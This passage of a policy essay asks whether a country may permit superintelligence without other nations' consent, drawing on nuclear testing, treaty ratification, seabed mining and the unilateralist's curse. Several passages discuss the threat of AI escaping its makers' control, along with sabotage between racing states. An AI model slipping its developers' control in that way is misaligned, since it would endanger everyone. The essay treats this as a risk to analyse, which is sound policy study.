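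The two atolls belonged to the territory, which had its own elected assembly. On 6 February 1964 the assembly's standing committee gave the atolls to the French state free of charge, with three members voting in favour and two abstaining. Soldiers and engineers had begun preparing the site the year before. The territory's best-known politician, Pouvanaa a Oopa, was in exile in mainland France after a conviction that a French court annulled in 2018, long after his death.

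This is as close as any of the cases comes to a vote by representatives of the people exposed. But the five politicians who took part were voting on a transfer of land, and they could not have known how much fallout to expect. Polynesians also elected a member of the National Assembly in Paris, but the Assembly had not approved the tests in any ordinary sense. To pass the 1960 law that funded its nuclear force, the government had used a procedure under which a bill passes unless members vote the government out of office.

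On 17 July 1974 France exploded a bomb called Centaure at Moruroa, and two days later the cloud reached Tahiti, where most Polynesians live. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues estimated in 2021 that about 110,000 people might have received more than one millisievert of radiation. That dose is the threshold in France's 2010 compensation law, which now presumes that radiation caused certain cancers in people who were in the area, unless the state can show that they received less than one millisievert in a year.

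An inquiry by France's National Assembly reported on the tests in June 2025, 29 years after the last one. Its rapporteur, Mereana Reid Arbelot, represents French Polynesia. The inquiry found that the state had not properly informed or protected the population, and it made 45 recommendations. It said France should ask the Polynesians for forgiveness. It also called for abolishing the one-millisievert threshold, because the surviving measurements are too poor to show what dose each person received.

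### Australia and New Zealand go to court

On 9 May 1973, Australia and New Zealand sued France at the World Court over its above-ground nuclear tests. Both had voted in 1954 against asking the same court about American tests. Australia argued that every state had a right to be free of such tests. It also made two arguments that did not depend on a general ban. The first, which Margolis had also made, was that closing and polluting parts of the ocean infringed the freedom of the seas. The second was that depositing fallout on Australian soil without Australia's consent violated its sovereignty, because only Australia could decide whether to expose its people to radiation from artificial sources. New Zealand made similar claims.

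The sovereignty argument goes further than the no-harm rule because it does not require proof of significant harm. France could say that the radiation doses in Australia were tiny, but Australia replied that France had no right to decide whether to accept them. If the court had agreed, any country could have made the same argument against a foreign project that put its people at risk, though it would still have had to show that a risk that might never materialize was comparable to fallout that had actually landed.

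France said the court had no jurisdiction and refused to appear. In June 1973, the judges voted eight to six to order France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory while the case continued, and they made a similar order for New Zealand. France tested anyway that summer and the next. The Centaure cloud reached Tahiti while the orders were in force.

In 1974, French leaders announced that after that year's series of nuclear tests, France would test only underground. On 20 December, the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that this public promise bound France legally. The court said there was no longer a dispute to decide because Australia and New Zealand had got what they wanted. Four of the dissenting judges objected that Australia had also asked for a declaration that the tests were unlawful, and that a promise to stop did not answer that request.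 One judge in the majority, Sture Petrén, doubted that international law had yet developed a rule against atmospheric tests.

The court had said that either country could return if France broke its promise. New Zealand tried in 1995, when France resumed underground tests after a pause. The judges rejected its request by twelve votes to three because the earlier case had concerned atmospheric tests.

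The case produced a binding promise but no ruling on whether one state may expose another's people to radiation without consent. The two governments' campaign probably helped change French policy, although France was already preparing to test underground. A government sued over superintelligence could likewise ignore an interim order and continue the work until the case ended.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

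In the summer of 1942 a group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the bomb could become hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which might cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took the problem seriously enough to travel to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

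Teller and his colleagues Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the fuller argument in a report of August 1946, a year after Hiroshima. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they can form magnesium and helium and release energy. The reaction can sustain itself only if fusion adds energy to a volume of air faster than the hot air loses it as radiation. Both rates depend on pairs of particles meeting, so both rise with the square of the air's density. The density therefore cancels out of their ratio, which depends on the temperature.

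The physicists did not know exactly how readily nitrogen fuses, so they assumed a rate near the highest that seemed possible. Even then, the air always lost energy faster than fusion produced it. The smallest ratio of loss to gain was about 1.6, at roughly 100 billion degrees, which is far hotter than any bomb they were considering could make a large body of air. They concluded that a runaway reaction was not likely, but noted that the argument was complex and had little experimental support, and recommended further work.

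A few scientists decided that this risk to every person alive was acceptable. Congress was paying for the project through disguised budget items. Some of its leaders learned of the bomb in 1944, but there is no sign that anyone told them about the nitrogen problem. The United States could not have consulted foreign governments without revealing the bomb to the enemy.

The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Compton had told her he would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster was more than about three in a million. Bethe denied that there was ever a real probability of disaster, so the figure may reflect Compton's attitude more than the calculation. If he did use that threshold, it was a remarkable decision for one man to make. In a world of 2.3 billion people, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means about 6,900 expected deaths, some 6,500 of them outside the United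 States.

The scientists assessed other worldwide dangers in much the same way. Kunkle and Ristvet describe a meeting in Chicago in September 1952 about the coming hydrogen bomb test. Some oceanographers feared that the test might set off an underwater landslide and send a destructive wave across the Pacific, and they could not rule this out. The participants judged the chance too small to justify major changes to the test, but recommended precautions and warnings. An Air Force officer and an astronomer studied whether dust from the explosion would cool the Earth, and found no appreciable chance that it would. These studies were serious and their conclusions held up, but the people whose coasts and harvests were at stake did not know about them.

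### How far the record applies to AI

Nuclear testing shows that powerful states could expose foreigners to fallout, but it does not show that the people exposed had reason to accept it. A government that wanted to permit superintelligence could point out that states exposed foreigners this way hundreds of times and that no court ruled that they lacked the right. But no court upheld the right either, and Japan, India, the Marshallese, Australia and New Zealand objected. Under McDougal's own theory, a claim becomes law only if other governments tolerate it. The main testing governments eventually gave up atmospheric tests, partly through treaties.

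The history of nuclear testing also gives other governments a practical reason to speak up early. In 1954, defenders of the American tests could cite the Soviet Union's failure to object to a notice the year before. If a country says nothing while another prepares to build superintelligence, others may treat its silence as acceptance.

Governments tested their largest nuclear bombs far from their own voters. The United States tested smaller ones in Nevada but used the Pacific for Bravo, and France never tested a nuclear weapon in mainland France. A legislature that authorized a superintelligence project could not confine the risk of extinction to people elsewhere, so its members would share the danger, unlike the officials who left people on Ailuk.

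Fallout also left evidence. Japanese scientists found radioactive ash on the fishing boat, which exposed a test the Americans had hoped to keep quiet. Doctors could examine survivors, surveyors could measure the soil and the tribunal could value the land. Even so, the islanders received little compensation. If a superintelligence project caused sudden harm everywhere, there might be no early victims whose injuries could warn everyone else. A foreign government might also be unable to tell from outside that a dangerous project was under way.

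The nitrogen problem is closer to superintelligence, because both concern a disaster that would be sudden and total. It is somewhat reassuring that the physicists, who shared the risk, looked for the danger before anyone else had thought of it. They could also write down the two quantities that mattered, make pessimistic assumptions about the one they knew least well, and still find a margin of safety. Nobody has a comparable equation for whether an AI system more capable than its makers will stay under their control. Without one, a legislature would be relying on researchers' judgment, and the researchers disagree.

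A legislature might also rely on earlier systems having done little damage. Planners reasoned this way before the Bravo test, when they took the low fallout readings from 1952 as a reason not to evacuate people. Kunkle and Ristvet explain that most of the 1952 fallout had probably dispersed high in the atmosphere. Bravo, which exploded on a coral reef, threw up heavier debris that fell much sooner, on islands that planners had not evacuated.

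## Can ratifying a treaty supply the missing consent?

If Congress wanted Nigeria's agreement before it permitted superintelligence, the United States, Nigeria and any other willing countries could write the permission into a treaty. Each country would then ratify the treaty, formally binding itself under its own constitution. The shopkeeper in Lagos would get a decision by her own government, which the people of Bikini never had. But a treaty binds only the countries that ratify it, and most treaties take effect long before every country has done so.

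### From signature to entry into force

Negotiators agree on a text, and governments sign it. A country that has signed usually has to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify, but does not yet have to carry the treaty out. Each government then obtains whatever approval its own law requires and deposits a formal document of ratification with the government or organisation that keeps the official record. The treaty enters into force when the ratifications meet a condition in its text, such as a minimum number of countries.

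In the United States, the president sends a treaty to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee can hold hearings or take no action for decades. Two-thirds of the senators present must approve the treaty before the president can ratify it, and the House of Representatives has no vote on ratification. Thirty-four senators can therefore block any treaty. The 17 least populous states elect that many senators but contain only about 7 per cent of Americans.

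A British government can ratify more easily. Under a 2010 act, ministers lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and if neither House objects, they may ratify it without a vote. If the Commons objects, ministers can give their reasons and start another 21 days, but the Commons can keep objecting indefinitely. The Lords can only make ministers explain themselves. In January 2024 they voted 214 to 171 that Britain should not yet ratify a treaty on sending asylum seekers to Rwanda, but the government ratified it three months later.

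British ministers cannot change domestic law just by ratifying a treaty, so lifting a British ban on superintelligence by treaty would also need an act of Parliament. In Nigeria, too, a treaty becomes domestic law only if the National Assembly enacts it. But American presidents sometimes join agreements without asking the Senate, as Barack Obama did with the Paris climate agreement in 2016. A treaty intended to show popular consent would therefore have to require each country's legislature to vote for it before that country's ratification counted.

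No majority of countries can ratify a treaty on Nigeria's behalf, so its legislature could refuse, whereas Lithuania could not refuse the Belarusian reactor. But Nigeria might agree reluctantly. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one state forced another into it by an unlawful threat or use of force. Developing countries wanted economic pressure to count as well, but the conference that adopted the convention only condemned it in a separate declaration. A government that ratified a superintelligence treaty to keep its foreign aid would therefore have to honour the treaty.

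### Three rules for when a treaty takes effect

The 1963 test ban treaty needed ratification by only the three countries that had negotiated it to take effect. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in Moscow on 5 August, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it took effect on 10 October. The three countries had about 15 per cent of the world's people. Three were enough because they were giving up something dangerous, and nobody elsewhere had to accept a new risk. Letting three countries bring a treaty into force would be much harder to justify if the treaty permitted something dangerous.

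More than 100 other countries soon signed, but France and China stayed out and kept testing above ground. The treaty also allowed underground tests. President Kennedy promised his military chiefs a vigorous programme of them, which helped win over senators. The United States conducted more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. But much less fallout reached people in other countries, which was what most of them had been asking for.

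The 1996 treaty would also ban underground tests, but it takes effect only 180 days after 44 named countries have ratified it. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, all 44 belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, where governments negotiated the text, and had nuclear power stations or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia wanted India on the list, although India had already said it would not sign. India objected that the ratification rule put improper pressure on a sovereign state, and it blocked the text at the conference. Other governments then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

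Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported in September that Tonga's ratification had brought the number of parties to 179, but that nine of the 44 named countries were not among them. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023.

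The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. The vote was 48 in favour and 51 against, short of the two-thirds needed. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia gave America's failure to ratify as its reason for revoking its own ratification. One country's refusal can therefore give another an excuse to withdraw its consent.

A list like this gives every country on it a veto, including Israel, which has about one in 800 of the world's people. Even if each of the 44 countries independently had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be about 10 per cent (0.95<sup>44</sup>). For three countries it would be 86 per cent. The need for unanimity is a serious fault in a treaty that bans something, because one refusal deprives everyone else of the ban. But in a treaty to lift a ban on superintelligence,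 one refusal would leave the ban in place.

The 1996 treaty has probably had some effect even though it is not in force. The head of the treaty's organisation, cited in The Korea Times, said countries had conducted more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The largest nuclear powers had other reasons to stop, including experience from hundreds of earlier tests and better computer simulations. Their restraint is also fragile, since the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

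To take effect, the Paris Agreement needed at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Governments adopted it in December 2015, and it took effect less than 11 months later. No country could have blocked it alone, because none produced more than 45 per cent of emissions. Even the United States and China together, with about 38 per cent, could not have blocked it.

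Counting emissions ensured that the agreement covered many of the countries causing the problem, but it gave almost no weight to islands that the sea may cover. A superintelligence treaty might similarly count each country's computing power. The United States, which has most of the largest AI data centres, would then probably have a veto, and Nigeria would have almost no influence. That could make sense for a ban, which would achieve little without the countries that have the chips. It would make much less sense for a treaty that permitted superintelligence, because the countries that wanted to build it would be approving their own projects.

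### Countries outside the treaty

A treaty cannot impose obligations on a country or take away its rights without its consent. Suppose the United States and China ratified a treaty that let each of them develop superintelligence. Each would have given up its own objection to the other's project, but Nigeria and every other country outside the treaty could still complain that the projects broke the no-harm rule. If more countries joined, fewer would be left out, but those still outside would be in the same position.

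A rule in a treaty can sometimes become binding on countries that did not join it, as customary law, if countries generally follow the rule and believe that the law requires them to. A country that objected consistently while the custom was forming may be exempt. In Australia's case against France, the World Court did not decide whether a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests had developed in this way.

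### Acting against a country that rejects a ban

The principle that protects Nigeria also protects a country that wants to build superintelligence. If most of the world banned superintelligence by treaty and the United States didn't join, the parties could not accuse the United States of breaking the treaty. The draft superintelligence agreement would let its members attack an outsider's project, but they would need some other legal basis.

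Parties to a superintelligence ban could refuse to trade with countries outside it, within the limits of their trade treaties. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, members stopped importing the main ozone-depleting chemicals from countries that had not joined. This gave those countries a reason to join, and eventually every UN member did. Parties to the ban could similarly refuse to sell outside countries advanced chips or the machines that make them.

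Stronger sanctions, which would otherwise break the parties' own obligations, are lawful only if the target has broken the law first. The parties would have to show, for example, that the outsider had failed to take proper care under the no-harm rule. The UN Security Council could order measures against almost any country without showing that it had broken the law, because UN members accepted the Council's authority when they joined. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto measures against themselves.

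Under the UN Charter, states may use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission. In June 1981 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad, claiming that Iraq would use it to make weapons. The Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. A government that bombed a data centre because of what a future AI system might do would face the same objection, although it could argue that the danger was far greater.

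The outsider could also accuse the parties of hypocrisy, because they object to a risk they never accepted but want to impose a ban that it never accepted. The best answer is that countries exposed to a superintelligence project would have a right to protect themselves, whether or not they had signed a ban. Similarly, a woman may stop a man from firing towards her house even if the two of them have never agreed on any rules, because the threat comes only from him.

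On this argument, ratification does not give the parties their right to act, but a treaty could help them use that right responsibly by setting a common standard of evidence and stopping one government from deciding alone that a rival's project was too dangerous. The argument fails if the danger is imaginary, and it would sound insincere from parties that were running similar projects.

### Leaving a treaty

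Many treaties let their members leave. A party to the 1963 test ban treaty can withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar clause. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving that treaty, and it tested its first bomb in October 2006. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined, and left again in January 2026.

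Leaving a treaty can also require less agreement at home than joining it did. When President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan without a Senate vote, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed their case without deciding whether he had the power. Later presidents have left other treaties on their own authority. In 2023 Congress passed a law barring presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could protect a treaty banning superintelligence in the same way, though courts have not tested the NATO law.

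Even a small chance of withdrawal adds up. Suppose five countries could build superintelligence, and each had a 2 per cent chance of leaving a ban every year. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all five would still be members after 30 years would be 0.98<sup>150</sup>, or about 5 per cent. A country that left might not build anything, and the others might persuade it to return, but a ban that has to last for decades cannot rely on every government staying willing to take part.

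Governments could leave out the exit clause. When North Korea tried to withdraw from the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1997, the UN Human Rights Committee replied that members could not leave, because the treaty had no such clause and its drafters had meant it to last. Fewer countries might ratify a superintelligence ban on those terms. Those that did would need a workable way to amend it, in case researchers later learned how to build such systems safely.

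If a treaty permits superintelligence, a country that ratified it and then changed its mind could withdraw but would still face the danger. With a trade agreement, a country keeps consenting by staying in, and it can undo much of the effect by leaving. Its consent to superintelligence might matter only once, before the system existed. A treaty could partly solve this by requiring countries to ratify it again at each stage of development, while it was still possible to stop.

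### National law and the deep seabed

A dispute over mining the Pacific seabed tests how far a treaty with many members can restrain a powerful country that never joined. Potato-sized lumps of rock containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese lie on the ocean floor between Hawaii and Mexico, beyond any country's jurisdiction. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared such minerals the common heritage of mankind.

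The United States voted for that declaration. Congress acknowledged that vote in the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, but said the country had expected a treaty to define the principle. In the same act, Congress claimed a freedom to mine under the high seas, disclaimed any sovereignty over the seabed, and encouraged the Secretary of State to negotiate a treaty that gave every nation access. Congress expected the United States to join that treaty eventually, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *NOAA Finalizes Changes to Deep Seabed Mining Regulations*.

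Governments completed the treaty, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, in 1982. It put the minerals under an International Seabed Authority, which now has 172 members, including the European Union. A company needs a member state to sponsor it and a contract from the Authority, and members are supposed to share the benefits. This is a form of joint authorization, but a country that ratifies the treaty may have to accept projects it opposes. Under a 1994 agreement that met some of the rich countries' objections, a technical commission's recommendation to approve a project stands by default unless two-thirds of the Authority's governing council, including a majority in each of its voting groups, rejects it.

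The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never voted on it or on the convention. In 2012, 34 senators said they opposed the convention, exactly the number needed to block it.

The US government meanwhile kept its own licensing system under the 1980 act. NOAA, the federal oceans agency that issues the licences, lists two exploration licences from 1984 and no commercial mining permits on its page *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining*. Greenberg Traurig attributes the lack of permits to immature technology, missing environmental data and poor economics, so their absence is weak evidence that the United States felt bound by other countries' views.

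In April 2025 the White House's *Executive Order 14285* (2025) told NOAA to speed up seabed mining licences for areas beyond national jurisdiction. President Trump also asked officials to report on the feasibility of sharing the benefits internationally, which suggests his administration thought other countries might have some claim to them. The American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied that month. In January 2026 NOAA let companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together, and S&P Global's *US finalizes rule to fast-track deepsea mining in international waters* (2026) said this might position the United States to launch the industry unilaterally.

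In May, NOAA certified one of the company's applications, for exploration only. Two conservation groups sued in September, and one of them, the Center for Biological Diversity, says NOAA failed to release studies of the effects (*Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

A second application covers exploration and commercial mining across about 65,000 square kilometres. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that the company expected NOAA's decision by mid-December. Even a favourable decision would not allow mining to begin. The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA’s Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026) explains that after certifying the application, NOAA must still carry out an environmental review, take public comments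 and make a final determination.

The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, warned in March 2025 that unilateral mining "would constitute a violation of international law". That July, other governments rebuked both the United States and the company, according to Truthout's *World's Governments Fail to Agree to a Moratorium on Deep Sea Mining*. A year later, the Authority's members reaffirmed that it alone could regulate mining in the area (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026*, 2026). By then, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause. The United States replied that it had not approved any applications and that publishing them did not show what it would decide.

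The members could not agree, however, to ask an international tribunal for its opinion. The secretary-general's draft included a question on whether the rule against appropriating the seabed had become customary law. China wanted to ask directly whether a country outside the convention breaks international law by mining on its own. Many governments wanted more time to refine the questions, and Antigua and Barbuda warned that too narrow an answer could weaken the Authority. The members postponed the decision until 2027. Some of the delay was ordinary procedural caution, but governments certain of winning would have had less reason to wait.

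The Authority has more influence over the company than over the United States. Two of the company's other subsidiaries hold exploration contracts from the Authority. In January 2026 the Authority asked all its contractors about possible breaches of their obligations. The two subsidiaries went to the tribunal, which ordered the Authority to follow due process and clarify its questions. Member states must also refuse to recognize rights to minerals taken outside the convention's rules, so a member that let a refinery on its territory process such minerals might break its own obligations. A treaty on superintelligence could similarly affect companies from non-member countries through their data centres, suppliers and customers in member countries.

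Other countries have a better claim to control seabed mining than an American AI laboratory, because the minerals are in an area no country owns. Yet even a treaty with 172 members has not settled whether a non-member may mine them. A superintelligence treaty with as many members would be unlikely to settle whether a non-member may run a dangerous project on its own territory.

### Evidence of acceptance by outsiders

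The United States accepts much of the law of the sea convention, though it has not ratified it. In 1983 President Reagan said the country would follow the convention's rules on navigation and other traditional uses of the ocean, but he rejected the part on mining. This shows that a country can accept a treaty's rules without joining it, but the navigation rules suited the US Navy. It would be stronger evidence if the United States refused to issue a profitable mining permit because it accepted that the decision belonged to the Authority. A ruling that the mining rules bound every country would clarify the law, but it would not show that Americans accepted them.

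When a country outside a treaty obeys the treaty's ban, other countries can see that it is giving something up. People outside a treaty that permits superintelligence would have no comparable way to show that they accepted the risk. Because they could not opt out of the risk, carrying on with their lives would not show that they accepted it.

Better evidence would be an explicit statement accepting the risk from a government that had helped negotiate the treaty, had been free to refuse, and had not joined. Surveys or citizens' panels in that country would also have to find that its people agreed, including many who had opposed the project but thought the procedure fair. Some governments might accept the risk without joining because they disliked other parts of the treaty. But most governments that accepted the risk could ratify, so those that stayed out would often not have accepted it.

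## Would waiting for other countries' consent make the world safer?

The shopkeeper in Lagos wants to survive as well as have a say in the decision. If waiting for Nigeria's consent let a more reckless country build superintelligence first, she might prefer that Congress had not waited. But foreign parliaments might notice a danger that Congress had missed, which would give even Americans who care nothing about foreign consent a reason to ask for it.

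### The most optimistic country decides

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, thinking they could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have brought in rabbits, but it took only one who misjudged the risk. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use Austin to illustrate how, when any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic of them decides for all, even if they all care only about the common good. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

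In the paper's mathematical model, each agent's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error, and an agent goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. If the project's harm is about the size of a typical error, a single agent has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly approving it. With four agents, the chance that at least one approves it is about 50 per cent. If the harm is three times as large, that chance falls to about 0.5 per cent. The problem is therefore worst when the harm is hard to see, as it might be in a project that promises cures for diseases but carries a disputed risk of disaster.

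Within a country, laws often solve the problem by giving the decision to one body. But Bostrom and colleagues warn that where no international law applies, relying on national laws "would merely create a new unilateralist situation between nations".

Suppose five legislatures can each authorize superintelligence, and each independently misjudges a project 10 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one wrongly approves a harmful project is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41 per cent. Requiring more approvals reduces that chance but raises the chance of blocking a beneficial project.

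| Approvals needed | Harmful project goes ahead | Beneficial project is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

If every country must consent, one parliament's mistake is enough to block a good project. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and give the example of treaties that every signatory must ratify.

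The best number of approvals to require depends on how much worse it is to approve a harmful project than to refuse a beneficial one. If harmful and beneficial projects are equally common, requiring four approvals is better than requiring three when a wrongful approval is more than nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Requiring all five is best only when a wrongful approval is more than 729 times as bad.

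Suppose a harmful project would certainly kill all 8.3 billion people, and refusing a beneficial one would delay a technology that could prevent 31 million deaths a year, half of the total. Requiring four approvals would then be best for delays between about four months and 30 years. If only one project in a hundred were harmful, requiring three would be best for delays between about four months and 24 years. Letting any one legislature approve a project alone would be best only if a refusal delayed the technology by nearly 2,000 years. The error rate is invented, and a higher one would make every legislature's vote less useful.

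Unilateral action has sometimes done much good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, emphasizes an admission by Bostrom and colleagues that history may not support their advice. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies discouraged dissent so strongly that a push toward it was useful. Superintelligence also differs from a leak because it could cause human extinction, whereas humanity can recover from several bad leaks.

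Another essay, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, objects that the problem does not affect agents who allow for it. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, each of four agents should go ahead only if its estimate of the benefit is at least as large as a typical error. A parliament could likewise treat four foreign refusals as evidence that it had been too optimistic, without giving anyone a veto. But a government that thought its rivals objected out of self-interest would probably ignore their objections.

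### When every parliament relies on the same evidence

The five legislatures might all rely on tests by the company that wants to build the system. Suppose each still errs 10 per cent of the time, but half of those errors come from misleading evidence that fools all five at once. The chance that a harmful project wins a majority rises from 0.9 to 5.1 per cent. The chance that it wins all five approvals rises from 0.001 to 5 per cent, so requiring unanimity is hardly safer than requiring a majority. If the evidence is equally likely to make a beneficial project look harmful, requiring unanimity still blocks more than a quarter of beneficial projects.

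If the legislatures share all their errors, the chance of a mistake is 10 per cent under every rule. A second team of testers might then improve safety more than a second parliament would. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The AI commentator Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the companies are doing useful things but have not fully kept this promise, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Foreign legislatures that depended on a company's goodwill would have even more trouble getting independent evidence.

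Bostrom and colleagues also warn against letting only the countries capable of developing a technology vote on it. Some countries may lack the technology because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea, so the countries that have it will tend to be those that were optimistic about it. Nigeria's parliament would have less expertise than Congress, but also less reason to hope that the project was safe.

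### A rival that does not wait

If Congress waited for Nigeria's consent and China did not, a Nigerian shopkeeper might face a superintelligence that China had built with less care and would not share. Her country's right to refuse would protect her only if everyone able to build the system respected it. If China did not, an American official could sincerely say that going ahead without Nigeria's consent was the best way to keep her safe.

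Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, holds a version of this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. In a paper on the outlook for 2028, Anthropic says the countries that lead in AI can shape the rules for it. Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee that the Chinese Communist Party knew where it was behind and was mobilizing vast resources to overtake America. Anthropic has a commercial interest in continuing, but its argument could still be right.

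Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if a careful country builds the system, *R* the risk if its rival does, and *q* the chance that the rival builds it while the careful country waits. Waiting is more dangerous than building if *qR* is greater than *r*. If *r* is 1 per cent and *R* is 3 per cent, waiting is more dangerous when the rival has more than a one-in-three chance of building the system. But a country in a race may cut its testing short. If that raises *r* to 2 per cent, waiting is more dangerous only when the rival's chance of building it is more than two in three.

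This calculation assumes that going first stops the rival. If the rival builds its own system anyway, the world faces both risks, about 4 per cent in total, compared with 3 per cent if the careful country had waited. Amodei expects well-built AI to help defend against AI that others build carelessly, which would reduce the risk from the rival's system. But if the rival is a great power, an adequate defence might mean disabling its project, which it would regard as an attack.

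Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a race for dominance endangers every state, including the leader. A country that hurries may lose control of its AI, which threatens everyone. If it keeps control, it threatens its rivals' survival. They expect those rivals to respond with sabotage, from cyberattacks on training runs to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear standoff. If they are right, a country cannot secure a lead just by refusing to wait, because its strongest rivals have a crude veto. Countries that could not carry out such sabotage, such as Nigeria, do not have this veto.

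Critics at RAND, an American research institute, replied in 2025 that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. A nuclear power can wait to retaliate until after it is attacked, but a saboteur must strike before the rival succeeds, with only uncertain evidence of how close the rival is. The threat of sabotage could therefore start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the standoff stable could require care, and suggest clear rules on escalation and putting data centres far from cities. They also think voluntary industry pauses cannot end the race, so their paper gives more support to the claim that racing is dangerous than to waiting for consent.

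Chinese officials can make the same rival-state argument about the United States. If each government believes that it is the careful one, both will race. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the American assumption that whoever first builds AI of roughly human ability wins everything. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks why anyone should expect the United States to stay in control of an AI powerful enough to make every other source of national strength irrelevant.

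Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, his disagreement with supporters of a ban is mainly about whether countries can enforce one. If he would not, China is not his main reason for opposing a pause, and he must base his opposition on AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely.

### Whose refusal would slow development

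The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, according to *AI race needs a brake pedal*, an opinion article in The Korea Times. The American and Chinese shares match those in a 2025 study by the research group Epoch AI. These shares are rough because the study covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing power.

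On these figures, if the United States alone stopped, three-quarters of the world's computing capacity would stop. China would have most of the rest, but it would need five times as long as the United States to do the same amount of computing. Better algorithms could shorten that time, and a single training run uses only part of a country's capacity, so the United States would not have five times as long to wait. If China alone stopped, the United States would still have nearly nine-tenths of the remaining capacity. American restraint therefore matters more than Chinese restraint, and the United States is also in a better position to go first.

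Countries that make essential equipment could slow development too. Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Either could slow a project more by refusing to supply it than most countries could by shutting down their own data centres. Nigeria's refusal to consent would make a practical difference only if the United States or China had agreed to respect it. An agreement between those two countries could end the race, while wider consent would mainly add a check on their judgment.

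### Restraint by companies and governments in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific incident prompted the delay and that Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he said six weeks was very substantial when leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. The competitors he had in mind were American, so Congress could make them all wait without any other country's consent.

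Hours later, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that broke the rules. OpenAI's chief scientist has also acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their scores hard to compare, according to UA.News' Chinese-language report *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

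OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to preserve humanity's control over its future. The company says society must decide how much smarter than people AI should become. Like the October 2025 open letter, it leaves open whether that means one country or all of them.

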